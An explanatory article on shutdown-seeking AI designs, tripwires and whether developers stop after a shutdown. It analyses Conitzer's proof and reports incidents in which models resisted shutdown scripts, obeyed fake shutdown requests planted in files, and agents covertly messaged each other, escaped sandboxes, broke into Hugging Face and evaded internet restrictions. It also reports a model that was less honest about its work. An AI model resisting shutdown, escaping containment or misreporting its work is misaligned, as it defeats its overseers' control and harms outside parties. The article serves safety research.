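# After an AI Triggers a Shutdown: Would Developers and States Stop Building Stronger Systems?

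## What is a shutdown event, and why would anyone design for one?

A shutdown event occurs when an AI system is halted because it showed a dangerous capability or behaviour. Some AI safety researchers want to design systems that halt once they become capable enough to do serious harm, before they have done any. The idea matters most for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, because their developers cannot fully predict what each new model will be able to do.

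Suppose a company is testing a new frontier model in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what an AI can reach. The company has given the model the odd goal of switching itself off, but has put the off switch just outside the sandbox. Earlier models couldn't reach the switch, so they did the work their users wanted. The new model breaks out, presses the switch and does nothing else. Nobody is harmed, but the engineers now know that they have built something that can escape. They can stop building stronger models, at least until they understand what happened, or they can fix the sandbox and restart the model. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) describes a design of this kind and asks which option people would choose.

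Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, receives a reward when the outcome is good, and over many attempts learns to act in ways that earn more reward. But *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) explains that models will often do anything that completes the task, including hacking. Developers use sandboxes to confine the damage. They often remove a model's safety guardrails inside a sandbox to measure everything it can do, which leaves the sandbox as the main barrier between the model and the outside world.

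### Why an AI might resist the off switch

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", a line Conitzer borrows from him. A sufficiently intelligent machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee will understand that it fails if someone switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to disable the switch. It doesn't need to fear death or dislike people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues, 2025) calls self-preservation an instrumental goal, meaning one that helps with almost any other goal. If this is right, a plan to measure an AI's abilities and switch it off when they get too high has a timing problem, because the AI may be able to prevent the shutdown by the time the measurement shows it is too capable.

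In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that even if staying on would help a machine with the coffee, it doesn't follow that the machine will resist being switched off when carrying on would be a disaster. That conclusion needs extra premises about the machine's other goals, and Thorstad finds that nobody has defended those premises well. An agent may have many goals at once, and some, such as respect for what people want, can conflict with survival. A catastrophe would also thwart a great many goals.

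The experiments are consistent with both sides' views. In one that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When plainly instructed to comply, GPT-5 resisted in 0% of runs, o3 in 2% and Grok 4 in 72%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting once they were told how to comply. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that the company also found that scheming to avoid shutdown fell to almost nothing when prompts no longer stressed the importance of the goal.

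Newer models mostly obey requests to shut down. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) interrupted seven of them during software tasks with a request to stop, 63,000 times in all, and let them check a signature to confirm that the request was genuine. The models refused 0.8% to 3.6% of the requests, depending on the set of tasks. The highest single result was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B. Without the signature check, the refusal rate rose to 47.5% for Qwen on the same tasks and from zero to 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Some models confirmed that the request was genuine and kept working anyway. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, put off one shutdown because its fix was finished but not yet submitted, much like the robot in Stuart Russell's example that resists being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

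This evidence shows that models sometimes finish a task instead of stopping, and that the wording and the proof of authority strongly affect whether they stop. It doesn't show a model fighting for its existence. A safety plan that depends on the AI stopping every time would need more reliable compliance than this.

### Making shutdown the goal

If an ordinary goal gives the AI a reason to stay on, one could give it a goal that does the opposite. The mathematics of this goes back to Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They studied idealised RL agents, too powerful for any real computer to run, and defined an agent's death as the point after which it perceives nothing and does nothing. Take the agent's model of its environment, ν, and add up the probabilities it gives to everything the agent might perceive next. Anything missing from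 1 is the chance of dying:

L = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

Here h is the history so far, a is the action the agent is considering, and the sum runs over all possible next perceptions e. A dead agent collects no rewards, so death has a value of zero.

The agent's behaviour then depends on whether its rewards are above or below zero. An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 at every step values staying alive at 0.5 (the formula averages over future steps) and avoids death, which is worth 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes living worth −0.5 while death is still worth 0, so the agent takes the first certain way to die. In standard RL, by contrast, subtracting the same amount from all rewards doesn't change behaviour. The three theorists suggested using negative rewards as a safeguard. An agent with such rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, and nobody would have to specify in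 advance which behaviour counts as dangerous. They also pointed out that a suicidal agent is itself a hazard, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to end itself is a hard design problem.

The philosophers Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose an AI whose only final goal is to shut down. They place it in what they call an unfriendly environment, one that blocks shutdown until the AI develops a dangerous capability. If the developers are worried about hacking, for example, they put the shutdown button in a safe that opens only to someone who can crack cryptographic codes, and they offer the AI access to the safe in return for completing tasks. An AI that cannot hack can reach the button only by completing the tasks. An AI that learns to hack opens the safe and shuts itself down, so it never uses the skill against anyone else. For an AI that should stay offline,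 the developers can keep the shutdown procedure on a website. For one that should obey orders, they can order it not to shut down, so that it can reach its goal only by disobeying.

Shutdown also has some advantages as a goal. It is easier to define than human flourishing, because it can be defined as the AI's use of computing power falling below a threshold. Trainers can reward it directly by putting a shutdown button in the training environment and rewarding the AI whenever it presses the button. An AI that has shut down also does nothing further, whereas an AI told to make at least a thousand paperclips might keep making more in case it had miscounted. But training may instead lead the AI to care about the button for its own sake, which would give it a reason to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it.

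The best-known objection is that an AI that wants to be shut down has a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down. When Goldstein and Robinson posted a draft online in 2023, one reader went further, arguing that the AI might do serious harm on purpose because that would get it switched off fastest. The published paper treats such behaviour as a fault in the environment, which designers can correct by making bad behaviour a poor route to shutdown. For instance, they could respond with a slow shutdown, cutting the AI's computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone but is still on. That seems a fair answer for an AI that produces disturbing pictures, which is the paper's example, but it is a weaker one for an AI whose first misbehaviour is a catastrophe. Another reader asked what it means for an AI to want to shut "itself" down if it runs as many copies and can write and train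 new versions, and that question is still hard to answer.

Conitzer's version puts one sandbox inside another. The AI works in the inner one and communicates with people through a narrow channel, perhaps only text messages. The inner wall is deliberately weak. Breaking through it should take just enough ability to start worrying people. A simple, fast and reliable off switch sits between the two walls, and the outer wall is as strong as the builders can make it.

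For this to work, every dangerous ability must give the AI a way through the inner wall. Conitzer suggests a public website that lets the AI out, or simply shuts it down, when the AI visits it, so an AI with free access to the internet would have an exit. An AI that might manipulate people could exit by solving puzzles about what other people believe and intend, which would be easier than manipulating someone. An AI that can't find an exit falls back on a secondary goal of being helpful through the channel, which is how the builders get any use out of it.

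Conitzer describes several ways this could go wrong. The AI might shut itself down by blowing up the world, or first launch other AIs to make sure that it stays off, so its goal has to include shutting down quickly and quietly. It might waste its time looking for a way to shut down. Or it might work well for years, until people depend on it, and then find a way. To avoid this last problem, Conitzer prefers puzzles that an AI solves either immediately or never.

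### Has anyone built one?

No published experiment appears to have trained a real model to seek shutdown, or tested one that had shutdown as its goal. Martin and colleagues proved theorems about agents that cannot exist on a computer, and neither Goldstein and Robinson nor Conitzer reports any experiment. Eric Zhang proposed much the same idea in a 2023 forum post, *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, but granted that people might not yet know how to program such a goal into an AI reliably.

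The nearest thing to a trained example comes from Carissa Cullen and colleagues, whose work Thorstad describes. They trained small RL agents in simple grid games, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. Their reward scheme taught the agents to vary the length of the game at random and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time available. This gives an agent no reason to resist shutdown or to seek it, so it would not serve as an alarm. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes work that is also far from producing a model that seeks its own shutdown. The aim was to push a very small language model towards accepting shutdown, in invented scenarios where it must choose between the words KEEP and STOP.

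A developer could already try a crude version by writing the goal into a prompt. Conitzer expects trouble with this because a prompt is only one influence on a language model's behavior. A model with a trained habit of completing every task might delay its shutdown until it had finished its secondary task. Kimi's deferral in the tests by Biyani and colleagues looks like a small instance of this habit.

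### Self-shutdown, tripwires and halts ordered by people

In a self-shutdown, the AI switches itself off because its developers gave it that goal. If they make shutting down require a particular ability, a shutdown demonstrates that the AI has it. For example, an AI that shuts down by hacking into a safe has shown that it can hack, and one that does so by visiting a website has shown that it can get online. It is less informative when the AI stays on, because it may lack the ability or may never have acquired the goal. Goldstein and Robinson concede that their design does little against an AI that behaves well in tests to get out of the laboratory.

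A tripwire detects a dangerous capability or action and triggers a halt, whatever the AI's own goals are. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, give two examples: a monitor that reads the AI's thoughts for plans to deceive its developers, and one that checks whether the AI has modified itself. (In company safety policies the word can mean something else. Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses it for a level of capability that obliges a developer to add protections, and such a threshold halts nothing by itself.)

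Automatic tripwires already exist. Under rules that OpenAI published in November 2026, work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Goldstein and Robinson's website design has the same trigger, but under OpenAI's rules stopping does not depend on the model's goals. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, every research job must get permission from a central service each time it requests output from a model. Once a researcher or a monitor tells the service to end the job, the service starts refusing its requests within 35 seconds, whether or not the job cooperates.

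When a tripwire goes off, engineers know that something matched the pattern they were looking for. The match may be a false alarm, and Babcock and colleagues warn that developers who see too many false alarms may ignore or disable the tripwire. Tripwires also miss dangers that nobody thought to look for, and an AI that wants to stay on has a reason to avoid detection. Conitzer presents the shutdown goal as a remedy for this last weakness, because an AI with that goal wants to set off the tripwire.

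The remaining kind of shutdown is a halt ordered by people. It can cover more than one system, as when OpenAI paused RL on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026. It can also be slow. Stan (2026) reports that OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online. Some rules combine automatic halts with human review. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes one under which a suspicious process halts unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

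Another weakness of sending the order to the model itself is that the model may obey the wrong person. Biyani and colleagues hid fake, unsigned shutdown requests in files that the models read while they worked, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in response to 26 of the 32 requests.

A halt ordered by people, unlike an automatic alarm, shows outsiders that those in charge thought the danger justified the losses from stopping. But it is a less reliable measure of how dangerous the AI is. Conitzer doubts that people can always judge when an AI has become too dangerous, and notes that even when they can, they may be tempted to keep a useful system running.

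However the shutdown happens, the developer normally still has the model on file and can restart it. Goldstein and Robinson rely on this. They take an AI that shuts down before doing any work as evidence of a badly designed environment, and they value the goal of shutting down because it lets people "fail in a safe way so that we may try again". Conitzer sees the danger in trying again, and his proof that nobody will ever create a dangerous AI assumes that people stop building stronger AIs after the first shutdown.

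## Why does the safety argument depend on people stopping?

Conitzer wrote the proof to show what his design assumes, and he acknowledges that the proof's assumptions are strong. The proof describes each AI by a capabilities vector, a list with one score for each ability, such as hacking or persuasion. One AI counts as weaker than another if it scores lower on every ability.

Let c be the vector of any dangerous AI, meaning one that could break out of the outer sandbox, manipulate people, launch further AIs or do some other serious harm. Conitzer assumes that for every such c there is a weaker vector a for which four things hold:

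- 1(a): An AI with the abilities in a, or with any greater abilities, can break out of the inner sandbox.
- 1(b): At some point people will try out an AI with a vector b, stronger than a and weaker than c, and they will finish evaluating it before they try anything more powerful.
- 1(c): That AI will immediately break out of the inner sandbox and press the off switch.
- 1(d): People will then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

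According to the theorem, nobody will ever create a dangerous AI under these assumptions. To prove it, suppose somebody does create one, with vector c. By 1(b), people must have tried an AI with vector b first, because b is weaker than c. By 1(a), that AI could break out, and by 1(c) it did and pressed the switch. So there was a shutdown before the dangerous AI existed.

There is no contradiction yet, because people could have watched b shut down and then built c. The contradiction appears only in the last line of the proof. By 1(d), people stopped creating stronger AI when b shut down, and c is stronger than b, so nobody created c.

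Without 1(d), the assumption that people will stop, the other three assumptions establish only that a warning comes before the danger. The legal scholar Perez (2026) calls 1(d) "an assumption no engineer can supply" in *The Law of Stop*. The other assumptions also depend on people, who have to think of every dangerous ability when they build the exits and have to improve their models in small steps. Better tests and smaller steps would help with those assumptions, but no improvement to the sandbox makes people more likely to stop.

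The assumption is that "we" will stop, and the proof works only if "we" includes everyone able to build c. In a comment on *Superintelligence 13*, notes for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a political scientist pointed out that people who discuss controlling AI keep writing "we" and "us", but politics always includes "them". The stop must also be permanent, because the theorem is that nobody will *ever* create a dangerous AI. A two-week pause, like OpenAI's in the summer of 2026, doesn't satisfy 1(d).

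In other ways, 1(d) is less restrictive than it may seem. People can keep using the weaker models they already have and even build some new ones. Suppose the AI that shut down scored 46 for hacking and 10 for persuasion. A new model that scores 20 for hacking and 50 for persuasion is not stronger in the proof's sense, so 1(d) allows it. The proof deals with such models separately, because its assumptions must hold for every dangerous vector. Before anyone could build a dangerously persuasive AI, a less persuasive one would have to find its own exit and shut down. But in practice, new frontier models tend to be better at many things at once, so 1(d) would rule out most of what developers want to build next.

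### What happens when people move the exit

An example shows what people lose if they strengthen the inner sandbox after each shutdown instead of stopping. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured a real AI on such a scale. Suppose a single score measures everything an AI can do. An AI becomes dangerous at 60, and any AI that scores 40 or more can get through the exit to the off switch. A company plans five models, which score 30, 38, 46, 54 and 62.

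| Model's score | If people stop at the first shutdown | If people raise the exit by 10 after each shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Works normally | Works normally |
| 38 | Works normally | Works normally |
| 46 | Shuts down, and people stop | Shuts down, and people raise the exit to 50 |
| 54 | Nobody builds it | Shuts down, and people raise the exit to 60 |
| 62 | Nobody builds it | Can get through the exit, but is already dangerous |

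If people stop at the first shutdown, the strongest model they ever build scores 46, 14 points below the danger line of 60. If they keep raising the exit, the last shutdown before the line comes at 54, and the next can't come until 62, 2 points past it.

The model that scores 62 may press the switch and do nothing else, but it could also launch other AIs first. Either way, people have now created the dangerous AI that, according to the theorem, they would never create. Raising the exit again, to 70, would make matters worse, because the model's goal would still be to shut down but it could no longer reach the switch as its builders intended. That would give it an incentive to use its dangerous abilities to get switched off another way, perhaps by manipulating the staff.

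The protection comes from the gap between the exit and the danger line. The gap starts at 20 points and shrinks by 10 with each hardening. As long as it is at least as wide as the largest step from one model to the next, which is 8 points here, no model can jump over it. Write d for the score at which danger begins, e for the original exit, h for the amount people add each time and s for the largest step between models. After k hardenings, people can count on another warning before the danger only if

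d − e − kh ≥ s

One hardening leaves a gap of 10, which is enough, but a second leaves none. Larger steps between models remove the protection sooner. If the company had skipped the model at 54 and gone from 46 to 62, a single hardening would have eliminated the warning. A developer that restarts with a harder exit therefore needs to improve its models more slowly than before, although one in a hurry to restart is unlikely to want that.

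Unlike the reader, the company in this example can't see the danger line. When a model escapes at 46, the company makes escape harder, and the same model then does useful work without incident. The same thing happens at 54. Each time, the company's experience suggests that hardening is a good solution.

The absence of a shutdown also becomes less informative. At first, if a model stays on, people can infer that it scores below 40, provided that shutting down really is its goal. After two hardenings, they can infer only that it scores below 60. Perez, drawing on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes a similar problem with warning shots, which are incidents short of catastrophe that reveal a larger danger. A more capable AI may avoid the misbehaviour that people would detect, so a fall in the number of incidents could mean that the danger has become harder to see.

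### Is it reasonable to try again?

Goldstein and Robinson count the chance to restart as a benefit of their design. They expect people to get better at designing the AI's environment as AIs improve, possibly with help from shutdown-seeking AIs that have passed their tests. They also suggest that developers could use shutdown-seeking AIs to work out a safe development process, with many chances to get it right, and then switch to AIs with other goals. They concede that the AIs released to the public would then have no shutdown goal to act as a tripwire.

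Conitzer thinks that if people immediately restart with a version that finds it harder to shut itself down, the original failsafe was "pointless". He worries about an arms race in which developers keep strengthening the inner sandbox to get work out of more and more capable models. Still, he allows that restarting might make sense if people had studied what happened and learned enough to be comfortable going on.

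This disagreement is partly about where the exit should be. On the scale above, Goldstein and Robinson's ideal exit is at 60, because an AI that shuts down earlier does less useful work. A shutdown at 46 then looks like a design fault that raising the exit would repair. But Conitzer's theorem requires the exit to open before the danger begins, so raising it removes some of the protection.

Whether to try again should also depend on how the AI reached its shutdown button. Suppose the button is in a safe, and the engineers discover that the AI opened the safe with a code somebody had left in a file it could read. The AI hasn't shown that it can hack, so deleting the file and restarting is reasonable. If the AI cracked the code itself, a better lock will keep it away from the button, but the AI will be just as good at hacking as before.

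In the second case the engineers have more to find out. They need to know whether the AI could use the same skill against systems outside the sandbox, and what else it can do, since the training that made it better at hacking may have improved other abilities. They also need some evidence about where the danger begins. Suppose that in the numerical example, a careful study after the shutdown at 46 showed that danger begins at 80 rather than 60. Raising the exit to 50 would then leave a gap of 30 points, wider than the original one. Without that finding, raising it to 50 would halve the original gap. Knowing how to build a stronger sandbox doesn't justify a restart unless people have also learned something about the danger.

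Conitzer's condition for going on, that people should be comfortable with it, is easy to meet. He fears that in an arms race, developers will become comfortable with ever larger risks. A developer could set itself a stricter condition by writing down, before it studies the shutdown, which findings would lead it to keep the model off.

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping an AI, and none fully explains when it may restart. In one recent case, the restart did depend on evidence. Anthropic withdrew its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 after a US government order, and brought them back in stages after training a filter to block a known way around their safeguards. Like many repairs, the filter blocked a method that somebody had already demonstrated, though this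 case concerned misuse by people rather than an escape by the models.

Conitzer doubts that repairs of this kind are enough. People may convince themselves that the ability behind a shutdown was harmless, or address its risks, and still encounter a dangerous ability later, one that nobody anticipated. Assumption 1(a) requires an exit for every dangerous ability, but people can build exits only for the ones they think of.

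A shutdown can sometimes protect people even from a danger they overlooked. Conitzer points out that a model might gain an ability that lets it shut itself down before it gains a dangerous one that doesn't. For example, a model might be close to being able to design new pathogens, a risk its builders never considered, but learn to hack first and shut itself down. If the builders stop there, they are safe from the pathogens as well. If they treat the shutdown as a hacking problem, fix the security flaw and carry on, the next model may become able to design pathogens without triggering a shutdown. So even a correct diagnosis of the shutdown can lead people to restart too early.

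This argument seems to count against every restart, even one after a harmless accident with a file, because there will always be dangers that nobody has thought of. That is awkward for anyone who wants to learn from mistakes. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, sees the control of AI as ordinary engineering, in which machines make mistakes and people keep correcting them. Engineers have made many other machines safe this way, but they could do so because they survived the early failures. A self-shutdown makes one failure survivable, but it doesn't guarantee that the next failure will also end in a shutdown. Another shutdown becomes less likely each time people raise the exit without learning where the danger begins.

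Restarts may also change how the AI behaves. When Goldstein and Robinson posted their draft online, one reader pointed out that the AI must not care about being switched on again. If it does care, it may try to seize control of the on switch as well, or destroy itself so thoroughly that nobody can restart it. In the published paper, Goldstein and Robinson think that an AI that wants only a temporary shutdown might first set up cyber defences so that people can't disable it for good while it is off, and that an AI that wants a permanent shutdown would have less reason to do this. But if developers restart every model that shuts down, pressing the off switch won't give the second kind of AI what it wants, so it has a reason to look for a way to prevent restarts. Breaking 1(d) would therefore also make 1(c), the assumption that the AI simply presses the off switch, less likely to hold.

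### Other plans that rely on an alarm

With very little change, the theorem also covers plans that don't involve a shutdown goal. If a developer relies on a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, or on a test of how well it can hack, assumptions 1(a) to 1(c) become the single claim that the alarm will go off before the AI is dangerous. Assumption 1(d) stays the same. Better monitors and tests make the claim about the alarm more believable, but they don't support 1(d). Conitzer notes that his worry applies to any approach in which people shut an AI down after detecting something disconcerting. It also applies to an AI that never resists being shut down, because people still have to turn it off and leave it off.

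*Superintelligence 13* reached a similar view of tripwires and confinement. It argues that these methods only stall a dangerous AI, and that somebody less careful will soon build an unconfined one that overtakes it. Slowing down AI research likewise helps only while people look for a better solution. But the notes add that this view may be too pessimistic, since a confined AI might be almost as useful as one that shares its makers' goals, or might help people reach a more stable situation. If so, people would need to stop only until they had found that better solution. This is less than 1(d) requires, but it would still take much longer than repairing a sandbox.

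People can fail to act even on an obvious alarm. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a railway station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Perez acknowledges that the case is unusual, citing research that found at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. People who monitor a machine that rarely goes wrong also tend to become less attentive, which is a problem for any safety plan whose alarm should almost never sound.

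Perez also had two language models classify incidents from a public database of harm involving AI. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Because the database records harm, it tends to miss cases in which somebody stopped an AI in time, so the figure doesn't show how often people ignore alarms. Perez also attributes the failure to stop these systems to a lack of legal authority or technical means, not to people choosing to keep them running.

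A self-shutdown avoids some of these difficulties because the dangerous system stays off until someone decides to turn it back on. With a monitor that only alerts the staff, the system keeps running while everyone hesitates. However, a self-shutdown does not stop a stronger model that is already in training elsewhere.

Someone may well want to turn the AI back on after it shuts down. Goldstein and Robinson use the term "safety tax" for the useful work that people give up to make an AI safe, and warn that a high tax gives firms a reason to build AIs without the safety measure. Thorstad argues that the technical solutions proposed for the shutdown problem have a high safety tax because they make models perform worse. A shutdown goal makes the developer lose most of that work at once, when its best model so far stops working. The quickest way to get that model back is to make it harder for the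 model to shut itself down.

### When people need the system that stopped

The pressure to restart would be greatest if people had come to rely on the AI. In a 2015 talk, Nick Bostrom said that a dangerous machine might not be easy to switch off once people had grown dependent on it, and asked where the off switch to the internet was (IBTimes UK, *AI expert Nick Bostrom*). *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* lists dependence among the dangers of a confined AI that only answers questions.

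If an AI finds the exit only after people have come to need it, people could go back to a slightly weaker model that never got out. Conitzer thinks this could work if the shutdown doesn't do too much damage straight away. But the AI may have got out because of a change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery that makes one of the exit puzzles easier, and older models could use that discovery too. In the numerical example, this would be like the exit falling from 40 to 28. The models that score 30 and 38, which had always worked normally, would then shut down too, and people would have nothing to go back to.

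Dependence on the AI also changes the case for restarting it. In the numerical example, people who stop at 46 lose only some extra usefulness. But if the AI runs a power grid or a hospital's supplies, people may die while it is off, and restarting it with a harder exit could be the least harmful choice that day. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the usual argument for an off switch assumes that people can interrupt an AI "without creating an even greater hazard". That assumption can fail when the AI supports essential services. People could in principle restart the old model and still keep to 1(d), as long as they build nothing stronger. But if they make the exit harder to restore those services, they also lose some of the warning they would get from the next model.

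Chemical plants have a similar problem. An abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so, as Perez explains, trained operators shut a plant down in a set order. If a city depends on an AI, the quick shutdown that Conitzer wants is dangerous in the same way, and it happens when the AI finds the exit, whether or not the operators are ready. If the AI solves an exit puzzle either at once or never, the shutdown would most likely happen during testing, before anyone depends on the AI.

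## What did OpenAI do after its models broke containment in 2026?

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI halted parts of its work several times because its models had got past their restrictions or looked capable of it. Nobody appears to have built an AI that seeks its own shutdown, so these halts are some of the best evidence on assumption 1(d), that people stop building stronger AI after a shutdown. The halts came during training and testing, when OpenAI could switch a model off without taking away a service anyone relied on, so stopping is unlikely to get much easier than it was then.

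### A repair that failed the same day

In May and June, OpenAI began training several research models that it didn't plan to release. It ran many copies of them as agents, which work through tasks on their own using software tools. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. An internal team noticed both in late May.

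A security tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced it to the agents' improvised message board. They decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded an internal service and knocked it out. The security team withdrew the access the agents had gained and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's timeline dates the rebuilt service to July 8. Containment failed again that day, when the agents got back online and set up a new message board.

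The people leading the repair fixed a broken service and closed the gaps they knew about, but they didn't know about the first message board, which colleagues had seen an agent using in May. This is a small example of what Conitzer fears, that people will make repairs and restart before they have found out what the AI can do.

### The Hugging Face incident

One of the evaluations that OpenAI restarted measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards. Some of the 898 tasks may have no solution, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere, including at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

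The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on July 11. Axios reports that they ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. One of the unreleased research models did most of this, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, played a smaller part.

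Hugging Face ended the attack on its own two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI didn't begin to stop the evaluation runs until July 19, eight days after the break-in began, following an alert from its own security monitoring. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in by then, without knowing who was behind it.

OpenAI then stopped much more than it had in early July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company immediately halted its frontier models in any research run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of executing code "fairly quickly", then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. It also delayed its frontier RL runs. In an update to its first public notice about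 the incident, OpenAI (2026) added that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI's products ran without interruption.

### The August pause

A test result led to the next halt. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This level comes from the company's Preparedness Framework, a policy first published in 2023 that sets out what OpenAI will do as its models gain dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can attack many well-defended real systems through previously unknown flaws without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal.

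OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, although the model had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

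On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. It had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini adds that OpenAI had never paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns before.

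During the two-week pause, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, tested them by attacking them, and extended its monitoring to more runs. Astra workloads had to move to environments that met the new security standard. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, and a significant number of workloads had still not moved by August 18.

For the largest run, OpenAI wanted to check its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models were aligned, meaning that they behave as intended and accept human oversight. This condition was more demanding than the others because it covered the models' behavior as well as OpenAI's ability to confine them. OpenAI didn't say how much evidence would be enough or when it expected to have it.

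OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But in a post published the same day, it named the Hugging Face incident and Astra as the two developments that had made the work more urgent. So it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown OpenAI would have accepted without a break-in at another company.

The slowdown delayed GPT-6 Astra only briefly. Axios reported on August 26 that OpenAI was still delaying the release, but by the end of September the model had been out for a little under a month.

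### The run that did not stop

On September 20, an agent in a training run was using biographical clues to identify the writer of a blog post. It could search a stored copy of the web but was not supposed to have access to the live internet. When its searches failed, it found a way around the restriction and began asking a public chatbot questions. The chatbot told it that the capital of France is Paris, and the agent then sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from its task, and the other four were about how to get wider access to the web.

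OpenAI's monitoring caught this. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, which left people confused about whether it should have. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI had a 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm. If this was one of those alerts, staff took five times as long.

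OpenAI then went further than it had in August, pausing all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. Its safety case, the structured argument that the training was safe enough to proceed, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. The agent had shown that this was false, and because the assumption was in writing, it was harder to treat the incident as a minor fault.

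OpenAI also announced that it would not resume training that model, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. Before the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI had sometimes rewarded models for getting round their restrictions when that led to the right answer. The September agent broke out despite correct rewards, so fixing the rewards, a natural lesson from July, is evidently not enough to prevent breakouts, at least within a single training run.

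Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, to confirm that it had closed the gap and to test its defences further. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed RL and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, 11 days after the pause began.

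According to The Tribune, OpenAI reported that its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without the monitors noticing. This is a modest standard, because agents could still get out with some effort, or in a way that the monitors would notice. The monitors had noticed the September agent too, but it stayed online while people worked out what to do.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety organisations, announced on October 22 that a pilot review earlier in the year had also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that the groups had not verified the patches.

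### One model withheld, another released

During the September pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, this time because of how the model behaved in internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

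The cancellation was a sacrifice, because OpenAI had a finished model and chose not to sell it. However, the company planned to reuse the base model for further RL and for future GPT-6 models, according to the Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Mowshowitz welcomed the decision and thought OpenAI could easily skip a version because it was releasing models so quickly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) treated it as a delay, which in hindsight seems a fair description of what happened to the series as a whole.

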